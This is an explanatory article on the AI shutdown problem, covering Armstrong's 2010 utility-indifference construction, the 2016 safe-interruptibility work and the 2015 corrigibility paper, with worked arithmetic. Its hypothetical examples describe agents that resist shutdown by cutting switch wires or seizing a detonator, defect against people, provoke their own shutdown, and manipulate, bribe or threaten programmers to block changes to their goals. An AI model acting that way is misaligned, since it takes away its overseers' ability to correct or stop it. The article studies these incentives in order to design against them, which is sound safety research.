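# From Utility Indifference to Safe Interruptibility: Armstrong's 2010 Proposal, the 2016 Theorems and Their Limits

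## The shutdown problem and the basic terms

The shutdown problem is the problem of building an AI agent that people can switch off and that has no reason to prevent or cause its own shutdown. An agent is any system that picks actions to score well on a numerical goal. Few such goals include the off switch, but most make it matter indirectly, because an agent that has stopped running usually scores less than one that carries on. Two works treat the problem mathematically. Stuart Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) proposed altering an agent's goal so that the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing a chosen event, such as its own shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) proved that people can repeatedly interrupt certain agents that learn by trial and error without teaching them to avoid or seek the interruptions.

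Armstrong published his five-page proposal as Technical Report 2010-1 of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005 to bring philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists together on large questions about humanity's future. According to the institute's closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by one of its researchers, dates the institute's turn towards AI safety to around 2010 and Armstrong's hiring as a technical AI safety researcher to 2011, so the report comes from the beginning of that work. The OECD's profile page, *Stuart Armstrong*, describes him as a mathematician and philosopher. When he and Laurent Orseau wrote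 the 2016 paper, Orseau worked at Google DeepMind in London, and Armstrong was also affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley.

### Why an agent would touch its off switch

Suppose an agent gets 100 points for finishing a job and 0 for not finishing. It estimates a 20 per cent chance that its operators will press the off switch first, which would leave the job unfinished. Under plan A, the agent leaves the switch alone and gets an average of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 points. Under plan B, it first cuts the switch's wire, which loses it 5 points in time and effort, and then finishes for certain, for 100 − 5 = 95 points. An agent that picks the plan with the highest average picks B. Its 15-point advantage comes entirely from the job, because the calculation includes no value for survival and no hostility to the operators.

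Now suppose the designers anticipate plan B and give the agent 130 points whenever somebody presses the switch. Leaving the switch alone then averages 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 130 = 106 points, while cutting the wire still yields only 95, so the agent no longer has a reason to cut it. But the agent can now do better with plan C, which is to spend 5 points alarming the operators until one of them is certain to press the switch. This yields 130 − 5 = 125 points.

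| Points for shutdown | Plan A: leave the switch alone | Plan B: disable it | Plan C: provoke a press |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80 | 95 | −5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| 130 | 106 | 95 | 125 |

Here W is the value of finishing the job, S is the value of shutdown, p is the chance of a press, and c is the value lost by meddling. Disabling the switch beats leaving it alone when p(W − S) > c, and provoking a press beats leaving it alone when (1 − p)(S − W) > c. With the numbers above, plan A is best when S is between 75 and 106.25. This range narrows as c falls, and shrinks to the single point S = W as c approaches zero.

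A designer could try to make the agent indifferent by setting a fixed reward of 100 for shutdown. That reward is right for this job. If the next job is worth 300, the agent again has a reason to cut the wire, and if the one after that is worth 20, it has a reason to get somebody to press the switch.

These sums use terms from expected utility theory. A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible course of events, and the agent tries to make that number as high as possible on average. In the first version of the example, it assigns 100 to a course in which the agent finishes the job without meddling and 0 to one in which someone presses the switch and stops the work. The *expected utility* of a plan is the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities. For plan A it is 80. *Conditional expected utility* is the same average taken over only those courses in which some event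 happens. Under plan A it is 100 given that nobody presses the switch and 0 given that somebody does.

Armstrong calculates the conditional figure by dividing a set's contribution to expected utility by its probability. Under plan A, the courses without a press contribute 80 points and have a probability of 0.8, so the result is 80 / 0.8 = 100. He calls this the "intrinsic" utility of a set of worlds, meaning its utility if the agent were certain that the set would come about. W and S in the formulas above are conditional expected utilities of this kind, and his 2010 construction closes the gap between them.

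### The arguments that Armstrong answered

The chess-playing robot is the standard illustration of the incentive to resist shutdown. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that such a robot, built without special precautions, would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, summarized the argument about shutdown by saying that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play when it is off. The same reasoning applies to changes to the robot's goal. In an example from *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), published on Omohundro's website, the chess robot resists an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

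Omohundro (2009) argues from the expected utility theorem in economics that a powerful machine should be expected to have a utility function. On his account of the theorem in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture he gave in March 2008, an agent either behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function, updating its probabilities by Bayes' rule, or leaves itself open to exploitation. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller drives in circles, wasting time and energy, and anyone who notices these preferences can make money from them.

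The theorem describes an agent without such weaknesses, but it does not show that any given machine will be one. Omohundro concedes that markets and natural selection put pressure only on the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. His stronger claim is that a self-improving machine, inspecting its own design, would look for every possible weakness and remove those that take few resources to remove. This was a prediction, since nobody had built such a machine in 2008, and it is the only point for which Armstrong's report cites Omohundro. Armstrong considers it most likely that an AI implements a utility function, and he proceeds on that assumption.

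Armstrong introduces the shutdown problem with a person sitting in a room, finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the slightest hint of defection. This is less safe than it looks, because it leaves the AI's aims unchanged and only adds a step to its plan. The AI must now take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong writes that this step would be a slight difficulty for an AI of far more than human intelligence. In his lecture, Omohundro had made a similar argument about attempts to stop a machine from rewriting its own code. He expected a capable machine to treat any barrier as another problem to solve. If its designers gave it a revulsion against changing itself, he expected it to build a proxy agent to do the work instead.

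Armstrong credits the point about the detonator to a paper on "Oracle AI", which he and three colleagues had yet to publish, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. Yudkowsky (2007) wrote the chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection published by Oxford University Press in 2008. Much of it warns against underestimating what a machine more intelligent than any human could do. Yudkowsky also insists on distinguishing ability from motive. A machine with access to its own source code can change its goals, he points out, but that doesn't mean it has any reason to. Armstrong's proposal is consistent with this distinction, since an agent indifferent to the explosion could still seize the detonator, but doing so would take effort and bring no gain.

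Not everyone accepts that the incentive exists. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that an algorithm's goals have meaning only within the search space over which its designers defined them. More computing power lets a chess program search more positions and moves, but it never makes "stop the engineer from pulling the plug" one of those moves. This seems plainly right for an ordinary chess program, which cannot choose a plan that is not among its options. Omohundro, however, has in mind a machine that can model the effects of its actions on the world and on its own future. The argument about planning therefore applies only to an agent whose model of the world includes the switch and whose available actions include some way of reaching it. How many real systems meet this condition is an empirical question that neither the chess robot example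 nor the objection to it can settle.

### Agents that learn from rewards

An agent that learns from experience can come to avoid shutdown without meeting that condition. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that lead to higher numbers. Orseau and Armstrong introduce their problem with a warehouse robot, which this section uses to illustrate the terms. The robot can either stay inside and sort boxes or go outside and carry boxes in.

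A *state* is the situation the agent is in at a given step, here inside or outside. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as sorting a box or going out. The *reward* is the number the agent receives at each step, here 0.6 for sorting, 1 for carrying a box in and 0 for going out. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a model of states, actions and rewards in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The warehouse is an MDP if the robot's next location depends only on its current location and action.

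A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action based on what it has seen. "Always sort" and "when inside, go out nine times in ten" are both policies. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number that is at least 0 and less than 1, and a reward is multiplied by it once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts for 0.81. The *value* of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its future rewards. If the agent starts inside and γ = 0.9, the value of "always sort" is 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486 + … = 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6.

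Value plays roughly the same role for a learner as expected utility does for a planner. The discounted sum of rewards gives every course of events a number, so it can serve as a utility function. A robot that knew its MDP in full could compute the best policy. A learner doesn't know the MDP, so it has to estimate values from its experience, and interruptions can affect those estimates by changing what it experiences.

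Suppose it rains half the time at the warehouse. When the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it back inside, and it gets no reward for the trip. Ignoring the step the robot spends going out, an attempt to carry a box earns a reward of 1 when it isn't raining, while sorting earns 0.6. The designers intended this difference because carrying is the more important job. With the shutdowns included, an attempt earns only 0.5 on average, so a robot that maximises the reward it actually receives will stay inside and sort.

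The robot has learned to avoid shutdown without representing the switch, the rain or the person. The objection from search spaces does not apply here, because sorting and going out were among the robot's ordinary actions from the start. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct, and attribute the problem to the robot experiencing human interventions as part of its task when they should count as something outside it. In a richer environment, the same pressure could lead to worse habits than staying indoors, and the paper mentions an agent that learns to disable the button. An agent could also learn to seek interruption if high rewards follow it. The paper therefore aims for an agent that will not learn to "prevent (or seek!)" interruption.

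### Two separate questions

The planner and the learner need different remedies. Armstrong's 2010 report deals with the planner, which already has a utility function that the designers can change but may not fully understand. The designers have chosen one event in advance. Their task is to change the function so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not that event happens, without otherwise changing its preferences. The fixed bonus of 100 points failed because the value of carrying on varies from case to case, so the correction has to vary with it.

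The 2016 paper concerns agents that learn, for which correcting for a single interruption is not enough. People will interrupt a robot many times while it is still forming its estimates, and each interruption can push those estimates further from the task's true value. Armstrong had already suggested in 2015 that designers give a learner a compensatory reward equal to what it expects to lose by a change. Orseau and Armstrong describe this as a first attempt that dealt with the bias from a single interruption. The remaining question was whether a robot that people repeatedly carry in from the rain can still learn that carrying boxes is the better job. The answer depends partly on the learning algorithm. Of two standard algorithms, Q-learning passes the paper's test without modification, while Sarsa needs a small change.

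## 2010: Armstrong makes an agent indifferent to an event

Armstrong asks what the AI facing the guard with the detonator would do if it did not care whether the explosives went off but was otherwise unchanged. It might still defect, which is his word for turning against people. But seizing the detonator would add steps to its plan, and each extra step adds a chance of failure. If the AI values its own destruction exactly as much as a successful defection, it gains nothing by taking that risk. It will most likely defect without touching the detonator, and the guard can then press it.

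In a later forum post, *The germ of an idea*, Armstrong describes the wider problem he had in mind. A dangerous AI is intelligent, so it adapts to the countermeasures people set up. Indifference seemed to him a partial way around this problem, because an AI that is indifferent to a countermeasure has no reason to adapt to it.

The easiest way to produce indifference would be to set the utility of destruction equal to the utility of defection by hand, but this requires the designers to know what utility the AI assigns to defection. Armstrong points out that if they knew that, they would want to set it to zero or minus infinity immediately and would not need explosives. His method is useful only when the utility function is too complicated for people to follow and they cannot say precisely what counts as defection.

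Armstrong makes the AI indifferent to one random event, X, rather than to the guard or to explosions in general. X has two possible outcomes and is connected to the explosives. The simplest wiring appears in a 2010 online post that set out an earlier version of the idea. The guard's button starts a quantum measurement, whose result physics predicts only as a probability. The result is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, and the explosives go off if it is 1. The designers can make p as close to 1 as they like, but it has to stay below 1, because the method gives an explosion the same value as the rare case in which the guard presses the button and the explosives don't go off.

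### The construction

Armstrong uses *world* to mean a complete course of events. The agent begins with a utility function u and a probability for each world. The construction then takes four steps.

1. Collect all the worlds in which X takes place, whatever its outcome. Worlds in which the guard never presses the button are not among them.
2. Sort these worlds into groups, so that two worlds are in the same group E if they have the same history up to X.
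3. Split each group into E1, the worlds in which X = 1, and E0, the worlds in which X = 0.
4. Calculate the conditional expected utility of each half, U(E1) and U(E0).

The new utility function, v, is then:

- v = u in every world where X does not take place
- v = u in every world where X = 0
- v = u − U(E1) + U(E0) in every world where X = 1

The correction replaces the average value of an explosion with the average value of a dud, for the same history. It is the same number for every world in E1, so it moves them all up or down together. For example, the worlds without an explosion might average 10 after some history. If there is an explosion, a copy of the AI has an even chance of surviving on another machine, and u assigns 4 to the worlds where the copy survives and 0 to the others. U(E1) is therefore 2, and the correction is −2 + 10 = 8. Under v, the worlds with an explosion are worth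 12 and 8, which average 10. The agent still prefers the copy to survive, by the same 4 points.

According to his online post, Armstrong first used one correction for all the worlds in which X = 1. He grouped worlds by history only after Nick Bostrom pointed out that new information could break the indifference. The example has four equally likely worlds, two for each outcome of X.

| History before X | u if X = 0 | u if X = 1 | v if X = 1, one correction for all | v if X = 1, one correction per history |
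| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The X = 0 worlds average 1 and the X = 1 worlds average 0, so a single correction raises both of the X = 1 worlds to 1. This makes the agent indifferent at the start. But if it learns that history A is the true one, its utility is 2 if X = 0 and 1 if X = 1, so it again has a reason to interfere with the explosives. With a separate correction for each history, X = 0 and X = 1 have equal utility whichever history is true, so the agent remains indifferent after learning which one it is.

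### The proof

Armstrong defines a utility function as indifferent between two non-overlapping sets of worlds if its expected utility is the same given either set. An agent with that utility function therefore does not care how probability is divided between the sets. If the expected utility is 10 in each set and their combined probability is 0.3, together they contribute 3 to the agent's overall expected utility, whether the split is 0.1 and 0.2 or 0.29 and 0.01.

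Proposition 2.2 is that v is indifferent between E1 and E0 for every group E. Write V for conditional expected utility calculated with v. On E0 the two functions are the same, so V(E0) = U(E0). On E1, v is u plus two constants, and the average of u over E1 is U(E1) by definition. Therefore:

V(E1) = U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0) = U(E0) = V(E0)

Theorem 2.3 extends this to decisions. An agent that maximises v will make the same choices before X whatever the value of p. Observations before X rule out some worlds, but they don't break the indifference. All the worlds in a group have the same history up to X, so each of these observations either leaves the whole group possible or eliminates all of it, and the two halves stay equal.

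Once a history has led up to X, its expected utility under v is p × V(E1) + (1 − p) × V(E0). Both V terms equal U(E0), so the sum is U(E0) whatever the value of p. The agent therefore compares its plans by what each would yield if X came out as 0. It knows the true value of p, but before X it behaves as if it had the original utility function and were certain the explosives would fail.

(The printed proof has the probability of X = 0 as p − 1, which should be 1 − p, and the theorem's wording refers to different values of X where it must mean p. Neither slip affects the result.)

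### A worked example

Suppose a successful defection is worth 10 to the agent, destruction is worth 0, and disabling the explosives first would reduce the value of a successful defection by 1. Suppose also that the guard is sure to press the button if the agent defects, so p is the chance of detonation. Under u, leaving the explosives alone is worth 10 × (1 − p) and disabling them is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent disables them whenever p is above 0.1.

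The relevant history for v is that the agent has defected and left the explosives alone. In this history, U(E0) = 10 and U(E1) = 0, so v gives the explosion a value of 0 − 0 + 10 = 10. Leaving the explosives alone is now worth 10p + 10 × (1 − p) = 10 for every value of p.

| Chance of detonation | u: leave alone | u: disable first | v: leave alone | v: disable first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
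| 0.05 | 9.5 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

In the last row, an agent with utility v leaves the explosives alone even though it knows they have a 99% chance of destroying it.

This result depends on the 1 unit of utility the agent loses by disabling the explosives. If it lost nothing, both plans would be worth 10 under v, and the agent could choose either. In the online post, dealing with the guard first raises the chance that defection fails from 1 to 2 per cent. If failure is worth 0, ignoring the guard is worth 9.9 under v and dealing with the guard first is worth 9.8, so the agent ignores the guard. Under u, it would deal with the guard if the chance of detonation were above about 1 per cent.

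Indifference also stops the explosives from deterring defection. Suppose cooperation is worth 6 and the agent can't reach the explosives. Under u, with p = 0.99, defection is worth only 0.1, so the agent cooperates. Under v, defection is worth 10, so the agent defects. Armstrong accepted this when readers raised it. The explosives would protect people from an AI that had already defected, and anyone who also wanted a deterrent could add a second set to which the AI was not indifferent.

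One reader argued that an AI indifferent to the detonator would still avoid alarming the guard, who might have other ways to stop it, such as calling the power plant. The reader expected the AI to appear cooperative until it could overcome all the other countermeasures at once. Armstrong replied that indifference might still help, perhaps by giving people time while the AI dealt with the other countermeasures first, but he agreed that the explosives were not an ideal example.

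Indifference makes a successful attempt to blow up the AI count for as much as a failed one. Some readers mistakenly took it to mean that the AI would value its destruction the same as any other outcome, and so might as well blow itself up. The discussion thread *What is the mathematical implementation of indifference?* gives an example of how it works. A paperclip-making AI can make 1,000 paperclips, after which people kill it, or make 999, stay alive and then make 2 more. An ordinary paperclip maximiser chooses the second plan, for a total of 1,001. Indifference changes only the value of the first plan, by adding the paperclips the AI could go on to make if the attempt to kill it failed. If it could make 500 more, the first plan is worth 1,500 and the AI chooses it. If it could make none, the first plan is worth 1,000 and the AI still chooses the second. It never gains anything by setting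 off the explosives itself.

### Why X should be a quantum event

In the proof, X can be any chance event with two outcomes, and Armstrong mentions coin tosses and the future value of the stock market. For a real system he recommends a quantum measurement, or possibly a coin toss in a chaotic environment. If an AI could predict how an ordinary coin would land, then for that AI p would be 0 or 1 instead of one half.

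If p became 1, the correction would fail. Once the AI knows that X cannot be 0, the X = 0 worlds have zero probability and contribute nothing to expected utility. The AI then has to divide zero by zero to calculate U(E0), which it needs to work out the utility of an explosion. This could cause errors, depending on the program, and Armstrong counts it as an extra point of possible failure. With a quantum measurement, p stays constant and the division always has an answer.

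X also has to be independent of everything that happens before it. Armstrong uses this condition in Lemma 3.1, which extends the indifference from single groups to any collection of groups. Let S be such a collection, with S1 and S0 as its two halves. V(S1) is the average of V(E1) over the groups in S, weighted by each group's probability given X = 1, and V(S0) is the average of V(E0), weighted by each group's probability given X = 0. Because X is independent of earlier events, its outcome carries no information about which history came before it, so the weights are the same in both averages. By Proposition 2.2, V(E1) = V(E0) for each group, so V(S1) = V(S0).

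The lemma is useful in practice because an AI cannot distinguish every possible history from the start, so it has to begin with rough groups and refine them later. In Bostrom's example, an AI that cannot yet tell A from B may value both X = 1 worlds at 1. When it learns to tell them apart, it can revise the values to 2 and 0. These still average 1, so its earlier calculations for the two histories together remain correct. The lemma also lets designers test the AI if they have a cruder version of its utility function that people can understand. They can check that V(S1) and V(S0) are equal for whatever sets of worlds they can distinguish.

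Both uses fail without independence. Suppose X = 1 with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. The refined values are still 2 after A and 0 after B, whatever the value of X. But the X = 1 worlds now average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the X = 0 worlds average 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, because an explosion is now evidence that the better history came before it.

A reader of the online post built a paradox out of this kind of dependence. An agent buys a lottery ticket with a 1 per cent chance of gaining 99 and a 99 per cent chance of losing 1, so the ticket is worth 0 on average. The agent then arranges for a helper to try to kill it if the ticket loses, and avoids finding out the result. X = 1 means that somebody has tried to kill the agent. If X = 0, the ticket has almost certainly won, so the X = 0 worlds are worth about 99. If all these worlds form one group, because the agent has observed nothing to separate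 them, v also assigns about 99 to the worlds in which the agent dies. The agent therefore values the ticket as if it were certain to win.

Armstrong answered that X is one specified quantum event inside the detonator, not the attempt on the agent's life. The helper can only set off the detonator, and by then the ticket has lost. The correction compares an explosion after a losing ticket with a dud after a losing ticket, which is worth −1. The plan is therefore worth 0, the same as not playing. The reader accepted this and noted that part of the confusion came from grouping worlds by what the agent could observe. The five-page report groups them by their actual history.

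Armstrong (2016), in *JFK was not assassinated*, states a similar requirement for a range of schemes that make an agent act as if some unlikely event were going to happen. Assuming the event may change the probabilities of later events, but it should leave those of earlier events roughly the same. Otherwise the agent will act as if something about the past were different. Armstrong says this is why he always uses quantum events, chaotic processes or messages sent down noisy wires. A person's decision to press a button is a poor substitute because it depends on what the AI has already done, and using one as X raises further objections.

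### The filter and self-improvement

Armstrong calls the operation that turns u into v a filter, F, and writes v = F(u). Applying the filter a second time changes nothing, because the averages are already equal and the correction is zero. He calls a utility function F-invariant if the filter leaves it unchanged, and every F-invariant function is indifferent to X. When an AI rewrites its own utility function, its designers can ask whether the new one is F-invariant without understanding the rest of it.

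There is some reason to expect the agent to stay indifferent even if it modifies itself or builds a successor. The filtered function v is an ordinary utility function, so an agent that protects its goals, as Omohundro expected, would protect this one too. A successor that cared about the detonator would spend effort on guarding it, which would be a loss under v. Armstrong contrasted this with a rule that adjusts the utility function whenever new information arrives. Anyone who controlled the information could exploit such an agent, much as traders could exploit Omohundro's traveller, and a self-improving machine would remove the rule as a weakness. Armstrong's version includes all the corrections from the start, so the agent never faces a later change to its goals.

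The argument is informal at this point. Armstrong writes that "it feels evident" that an AI would replace one F-invariant function with another, as long as the filter does not put it at a disadvantage. He gives an example of such a disadvantage, in which another agent swears to blow up any AI whose utility function is F-invariant. The AI could also leave the filter in place but defeat its purpose, for example by raising the utility of defection in worlds where X never takes place. Armstrong concludes that keeping a self-improving AI indifferent would take great care. In the online post he adds that indifferent AIs have weaknesses that others lack, so they would tend to lose in a competition between AIs.

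The filter is also hard to apply, because people probably can't sort all possible worlds into groups with the same history. The AI would be much better at this, but Armstrong considers it potentially dangerous to delegate the task to an AI that is also improving itself and its view of the world. He proposes coding the filter centrally and keeping it simple enough to verify, so that it would be hard for the AI to drop the filter while fooling its designers.

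The method assumes that the AI has a utility function that someone can locate and edit. Several readers doubted this. One argued that an AI's values would be spread across many inputs and internal calculations, with no separate piece of code to filter. Another asked why designers who could inspect the function would need a filter at all, since they could simply check whether it favoured the outcomes they wanted. Armstrong had a good answer to the second reader, which was that the filter requires designers to know the function but not whether its results will be good. He had less of an answer to the first, because the method requires access to u. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015) later adapted the idea to agents whose utility functions change while they learn.

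### Changing the agent's probabilities instead

The filtered agent behaves as if the explosives will fail. A reader of the online post proposed an alternative that might seem simpler: making the agent believe that they will. The designers would leave u alone, set the agent's initial probability for every X = 1 world to zero, and scale up the probabilities of the X = 0 worlds so that they sum to one. In the worked example, the agent would then be certain of getting 10 if it left the explosives alone and 9 if it disabled them. Before X, it would behave as it does under v.

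Armstrong agreed that the effect was the same, but objected that the agent would have to believe something false. A very intelligent AI might work out that people had manipulated its probabilities, and why, and conclude that this made it less effective. It would also still prefer X = 0 to X = 1, so it might act to change its probabilities back. He also objected that the agent could survive to see an event it considered impossible. He had considered using indifference on an *Oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, so that it would not try to influence people through its answers. The answers would pass through a quantum process with a tiny chance of erasing them, and the Oracle would act as if the erasure were going to happen. If it actually believed this, it would see an event it considered impossible each time somebody read an answer.

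The 2016 post follows such an agent over time, one that assigns a probability of zero to the assassination of John F. Kennedy. If it had been in charge of his security in Dallas, it would have sent the guards home. After the shooting, it rejects the films and the witnesses as fakes or mistakes and concludes that there is a vast conspiracy. But as its investigations keep failing to expose anyone, it comes to expect that the next piece of evidence will also point to an assassination. Eventually it considers a single unrepeatable miracle more likely than a perfect conspiracy. By then its predictions about the future are almost the same as everybody else's. The agent still holds the false belief, but the belief no longer affects what it does, so it is a poor means of permanent control.

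In a reply to comments on that post, Armstrong gives a smaller example. Designers who want an agent to favour heads could start it with the belief that a coin lands heads two times in three. As the agent studies the coin, its estimate will move towards one half and the effect will disappear. If the designers instead double its reward in worlds where the coin lands heads, it will act as if the chance were two in three however much evidence it collects.

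Under a stricter scheme than the 2010 one, the Oracle gets utility only in worlds where the random event occurs. A commenter objected that an agent that acts exactly as if it held a false belief must also act on whatever follows from that belief. Once such an Oracle saw that somebody had read its message, only far-fetched worlds would still matter to it, so it would act on some far-fetched explanation. Armstrong agreed and proposed switching the Oracle off before that point. The 2010 construction avoids this problem because it adds the same amount to every X = 1 world in a group. An agent that sees X come out as 1 and survives therefore has accurate beliefs and ranks the remaining possibilities in the same order as u.

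## 2010–2015: Objections, and indifference to a change of goals

An indifferent agent plans as if X will be 0, so if X = 0 is linked to good news, the agent counts on the good news too. This problem appeared in the lottery paradox of 2010 and again in 2015, in a paper that used indifference to design a shutdown button.

### The lottery objection

The paradox first involved a simpler case, in which an agent buys a ticket and commits to killing itself if the ticket loses. Armstrong replied that an agent that kills itself after losing gets the same utility as if it had lost and survived, so it gains nothing. The reader then added the helper so that the agent would value the plan before it knew the result. Armstrong answered that the quantum event in the detonator happens only after the ticket has lost.

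He added that promises made before X can't break the indifference either. If somebody offers the agent a reward for X = 0, its expected utility for X = 1 rises by the same amount. A reward for X = 1 has no effect, because the correction subtracts it. The only exceptions he could think of were a technology that changed the probabilities of quantum events and a reward for giving up indifference itself.

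This defence depends on Armstrong's condition that X be independent of earlier events, which a person's decision to press a button doesn't meet. Suppose an agent chooses between two plans. The risky plan has a 50% chance of an accident and is worth 0 if one happens and 10 if not, so its true average is 5. The safe plan is worth 9. People press the shutdown button exactly when an accident happens. If the designers use the press as X, they set the value of a press equal to the average value of the worlds without one. Under the risky plan, that average is 10, because the worlds without a press are the ones without an accident. The plan therefore scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, and the agent chooses it over the safe one.

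The agent makes the right choice if a quantum event sits between the button and the shutdown mechanism. Suppose the event lets the signal through 99 per cent of the time. After an accident, people press the button, and the agent shuts down or, in the rare cases when the signal is blocked, carries on. The accident has happened either way, so carrying on is worth 0, and the correction sets the value of shutting down to 0 as well. The risky plan therefore scores 5, and the agent chooses the safe one.

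The version without the quantum event still fails when the worlds are sorted by history. People always press after an accident, so there are no worlds in which an accident happens and nobody presses. Without such worlds for comparison, the calculation divides zero by zero. If people sometimes failed to press, the designers could make the comparison. But a complete history up to the decision would include the state of the person's brain, which might determine the decision and make the comparison impossible again.

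The press can mislead the agent even when it is an imperfect sign of an accident. The next table uses the same two plans, with one correction for each.

| Chance of a press after an accident | Chance of a press without an accident | Chance of no accident, given no press | Score of the risky plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 0% | 83% | 8.3 |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 9 |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 10 |

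The more closely button presses correlate with accidents, the better the risky plan looks to the agent, so its mistake is worst when people use the button exactly as the designers intended.

### Agents that acquire new goals

Designers may want to change a running agent's goal as well as shut it down, perhaps because the agent is still learning the goal from them. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) examined when such an agent would have a reason to interfere with its own learning. The values it already has affect how it learns the rest. If it learns by asking people questions, it could ask leading ones, pick people whose answers suit it, or wait until they are tired. In extreme cases it could bribe or threaten them.

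His example, "Cake or Death", is named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent thinks its correct goal is equally likely to be baking cakes or killing people. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which goal is correct. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, because that is easier, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

A badly designed agent uses these same divided values to judge what it would do after asking. If the programmer says "cake", it will make one cake, which it now scores as 0.5. If the programmer says "death", it will cause three deaths, which it now scores as 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average, and the agent doesn't ask. The remedy is to judge each outcome by the values the agent would have after hearing the answer. The two outcomes are then worth 1 and 3, averaging 2, so it asks.

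This remedy fails if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". Asking then leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent does not ask. If cakes were the easier option, it would give up some utility to get the answer.

Armstrong derived a condition that removes this incentive. The agent must be unable to predict whether any of its actions will raise or lower the probability it assigns to a goal being correct, even if it takes some further fact as given. An agent that met this condition and knew its programmer would say "cake" would already value only cake. He called the condition "conservation of expected ethics", after the rule that a rational agent can't expect future evidence to shift its beliefs in a particular direction. But he didn't know how to design an agent that met it, and he thought it might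 be too strict to be useful. He therefore turned to the cruder method of compensating the agent for the change.

He had explained the idea with an example about charities in an earlier online post, *Proper value learning through indifference*. A donor gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks money given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. Somebody who wants the donor to switch to Oxfam can offer to give £9 a day to the malaria charity in return. By the donor's standards, the £10 to Oxfam is worth £1, so the total is still worth £10 and the donor has no reason to accept or refuse. With an artificial agent, designers can compensate the agent directly in utility.

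Let u be the agent's present goal and v its next one. The signal for the change passes through a random process that almost always lets it through but has a tiny chance of blocking it for good. When the signal gets through, the agent's utility function changes from u to:

v − E(v | change) + E(u | no change)

Here E stands for expected value. The second term subtracts what the agent expects to achieve under the new goal, and the third adds what it would have expected under the old one. If it would have expected 10 from u and expects 3 from v, its new function is v − 3 + 10 = v + 7, which has an expected value of 10. If it expects 50 from v, the new function is v − 40, which also has an expected value of 10. Adding or subtracting a constant doesn't affect the agent's choices, so from then on it pursues v.

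Armstrong's first formula followed the charity example more closely. It subtracted what the changed agent would still achieve by the standards of u, like the £1 in the example. This fails if v is u − 10, because the change doesn't affect the agent's behaviour. The compensation is then zero and the agent ends up 10 worse off, so it has a reason to resist the change. Subtracting the expected value of v instead solves the problem.

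Armstrong showed that, with the corrected formula, the agent pursues u until the change and v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking the change or bringing it about. It also doesn't care which new goal it gets, because each comes with a correction that cancels that goal's expected value. The proof also shows that the agent can behave strangely. If it can raise u by 5 now or by 8 later, but its goal will change in between, it waits for the 8. By then it no longer cares about u, so it gets neither increase.

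Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, later described all his indifference results in terms of such rewards. The rewards apply only to changes made by a route the designers have specified. When a reader worried that a saboteur could replace the agent's goal just as easily, Armstrong answered that the agent would resist any change that didn't trigger the reward. It therefore matters how the designers specify the route, and the formula doesn't help them do that.

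### A button that changes the goal

The same workshop, held in Austin in January 2015, included *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a paper on the shutdown button by Armstrong and three MIRI researchers. The paper calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, despite rational agents' usual reasons to resist. The four chose shutdown as a small test case and didn't expect anyone to attach their button to a real machine.

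"Corrigibility" (2015) gives reasons to doubt that two simpler approaches would work. Penalties for deception would leave the agent with a reason to influence people, so it would search for methods that fell outside the designers' definition of deception. Making the agent uncertain about its goal, which others later studied as the "off-switch game", would not protect people from a mistake in how the agent resolves that uncertainty. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might investigate whether opiates or stimulants worked better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it.

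The designers in their model have two utility functions. U_N describes the agent's normal work and may contain mistakes, while U_S rewards safe shutdown. The task is to combine them into a function U that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent a press.
3. It has no reason to cause one.
4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey the button too.
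5. Otherwise, it pursues U_N.

The agent takes a first action, a, observes whether somebody has pressed the button, and then takes a final action. Soares and colleagues first proved that a fixed reward for shutdown fails if it is too low or too high, as in the example of the 100-point job. A reward that starts at the right level won't stay right, because an agent that wins a lottery then has more to lose from shutdown, and one that suffers a setback may prefer the shutdown reward to carrying on.

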